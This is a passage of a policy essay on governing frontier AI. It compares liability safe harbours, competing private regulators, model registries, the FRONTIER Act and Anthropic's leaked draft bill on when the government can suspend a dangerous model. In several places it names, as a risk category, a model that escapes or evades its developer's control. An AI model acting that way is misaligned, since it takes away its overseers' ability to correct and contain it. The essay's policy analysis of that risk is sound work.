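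The theory also assumes that inspectors can recognise a careful company. They probably can for a medical chatbot that answers questions about common symptoms, since doctors can grade the answers. They would have much more trouble with a model that might escape its developer's control, because the tests are immature. The harm from such a model would also fall on strangers who gain little from it, so there is less useful activity for a shield to protect.

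### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from some liability. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose to let one of them oversee it. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people could not sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

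Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies, because models change almost weekly and any technical threshold soon goes out of date. Their standards might cover monitoring for illicit requests, resistance to users who try to trick a model, and government testing before release. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer could choose to stay under current law. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims. Ball's draft statute also preserves state authority over uses of AI and over general law, including the common law.

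In Ramakrishnan's example, a novice programmer breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under Ball's proposal, the wallet's owner could sue the thief but not a certified developer. This would remove developers' fear of liability for teaching programming well, which is a reasonable aim. But the proposal would also protect a certified developer that had ignored obvious signs that thousands of its customers were thieves, unless the private body noticed and acted.

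The main objection is that victims lose a claim against a company that could compensate them, and may be left with one against a thief who is anonymous or has no money. They also have no say in whether the developer enters the bargain. The law's effect would also depend heavily on how it defined misuse. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine's death resulted from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. A statutory definition that broad could end suits over a chatbot's harm to its own users as well as suits over crimes that users commit.

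The certifying bodies would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it may be to set weaker requirements. Ball recognises this risk and relies on government oversight of the certifiers to prevent a race to the bottom. The government would then need to know enough about AI to tell a good certifier from a lax one, although part of the case for private bodies is that the government adapts too slowly to do the work itself.

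### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or more effective methods, and any that missed the government's targets could lose their licences.

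The government might set a maximum rate of deaths for the medical service. If the target included only deaths the service causes, regulators would favour models that refuse to answer, so the government would also have to count the deaths the service prevents. It would therefore do the welfare analysis and leave the engineering to private firms.

Hadfield has also proposed a registry, a simpler measure that helps both agencies and courts. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments can't regulate models they don't know about. Developers would register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, as employers do if they fail to check that a worker is authorised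 to work. The government could therefore stop most commercial use of a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration, though copies that people run privately would be harder to stop.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, uses parts of both methods. It would create a registry of large developers. The largest, about five companies, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Each organisation would propose its own testing methods and could lose its licence if it stopped being independent, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous.

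The bill also writes a welfare test into the law. These organisations must assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, given the size and probability of each. A developer can pass this test without taking every precaution that is worth its cost. A model that would bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pass, because its expected harm is $1 billion. But in the earlier example, $100 million of containment would halve that expected harm. The developer could pass the bill's test without buying the containment, while a court that applied the Hand test would call that decision negligent. The two tests are more useful together, which is another reason why certification should not end liability.

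Private regulators may also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish lax regulators, which works if it can measure their results. It could do that for frequent harms such as fraud, but it could not use past results to tell a good regulator from a bad one at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

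### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a danger listed in the bill. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

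The dispute is mostly about how the government could stop a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency could do so.

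The FRONTIER Act uses the same damage thresholds and also requires an imminent risk, but it reverses the order of events.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When a court examines the evidence | Before the suspension | After a final order |
| How the court treats the official's judgement | No deference, according to a critic | It must uphold a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful |
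| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce | Need a licence for the largest developers |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and can last up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Courts generally can't review the provisional order until a final one exists, so a developer might wait six weeks before a judge can review it. The Secretary can also restrict only certain uses of a model, in which case the public would lose less than under a complete suspension.

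### Who has to prove the danger

The order matters because the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a judge decides that a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to suspend a model. One expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, and no past cases show who is closer. Neither Commerce nor the developer can prove whether the chance is above or below 1%, so the model stays in use if Commerce has the burden and is suspended if the developer has it.

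A welfare analyst would ask which mistake costs more. Suppose the model brings its users $10 billion of benefits a year, so that suspending it for three months costs $2.5 billion. A catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and the delay would give the developer time to prevent it. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the suspension is worthwhile when

p × $1 trillion > $2.5 billion,

which is true whenever p is above 0.25%. In most civil cases, a party with the burden has to show that its claim is more likely than not. If a judge demanded that much certainty that the catastrophe would happen, a model with a 40% chance of causing it would stay in use, at an expected cost of $400 billion. A judge need not read Anthropic's draft that way, because it refers to a risk of harm. But the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" leave a lot of room to decide how likely the harm must be.

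Near the bill's minimum thresholds, however, suspending the same model to prevent $1 billion of damage would cost more than it saved, even if the damage were certain. So it makes sense to require strong evidence, or impose a narrower restriction, when a danger barely meets the threshold, and to accept far weaker evidence when a danger could kill millions. A statute could lower the standard of proof as the possible harm grows, though officials might then exaggerate the harm to justify the restrictions they want.

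### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes several reactions to the bill. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, objected that an imminent catastrophe would not be enough to justify suspending a model. He said the Commerce Department would also have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give no weight to the department's expertise and would have to consider the harm a suspension does to the developer and others. Calvin also thought the bill would stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. He concluded that people would be less protected than under existing law.

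The eight states suing OpenAI have asked for orders barring further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin reads the provision's effect on state courts correctly, a state might win such a case but be unable to enforce the order.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the government could not block a model for enabling fraud or for endangering only a few people. This objection is weaker, because ordinary damages suits can deal with many such harms.

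The draft was also narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) listed four dangers in that framework, and one of them, AI that speeds up AI development, is missing from the October list. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June Anthropic asked Congress to override state law only in a "surgical" way. The October draft would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

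Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He preferred some of its provisions on auditors' access to information, although he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. He also saw a reason to limit the emergency power, which a president could use against a disfavoured company. Anthropic has some grounds for that fear after its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department earlier in the year. But the FRONTIER Act would also address this problem, by forbidding every other federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

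Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that the power to stop a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to urgent court orders against dangerous workplaces. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law, that companies would remain liable for harm below them, and that the draft preserved state common law on liability. The draft would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

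The comparison with workplaces supports involving a judge, but not imposing a heavy burden. Thezvi replies that in an emergency, officials can get a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. Thezvi also argues that a model could do irreversible harm, so the government should be able to suspend it immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. A short-term order from a judge could address much of this concern and still provide some protection against political misuse.

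Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and propose rules to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that David Sacks criticized the bill from the other side because he thought its definition of an advanced model would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the text as an early, private draft and one of several proposals before Congress.

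Whichever bill Congress prefers, the government can't prove a danger it can't investigate. Under Anthropic's draft, much of Commerce's evidence would come from an evaluator that the developer had chosen and paid. The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators of the largest developers and require a report within 72 hours whenever a company lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents or question witnesses. A bereaved family's lawyers can do both once their lawsuit reaches discovery.
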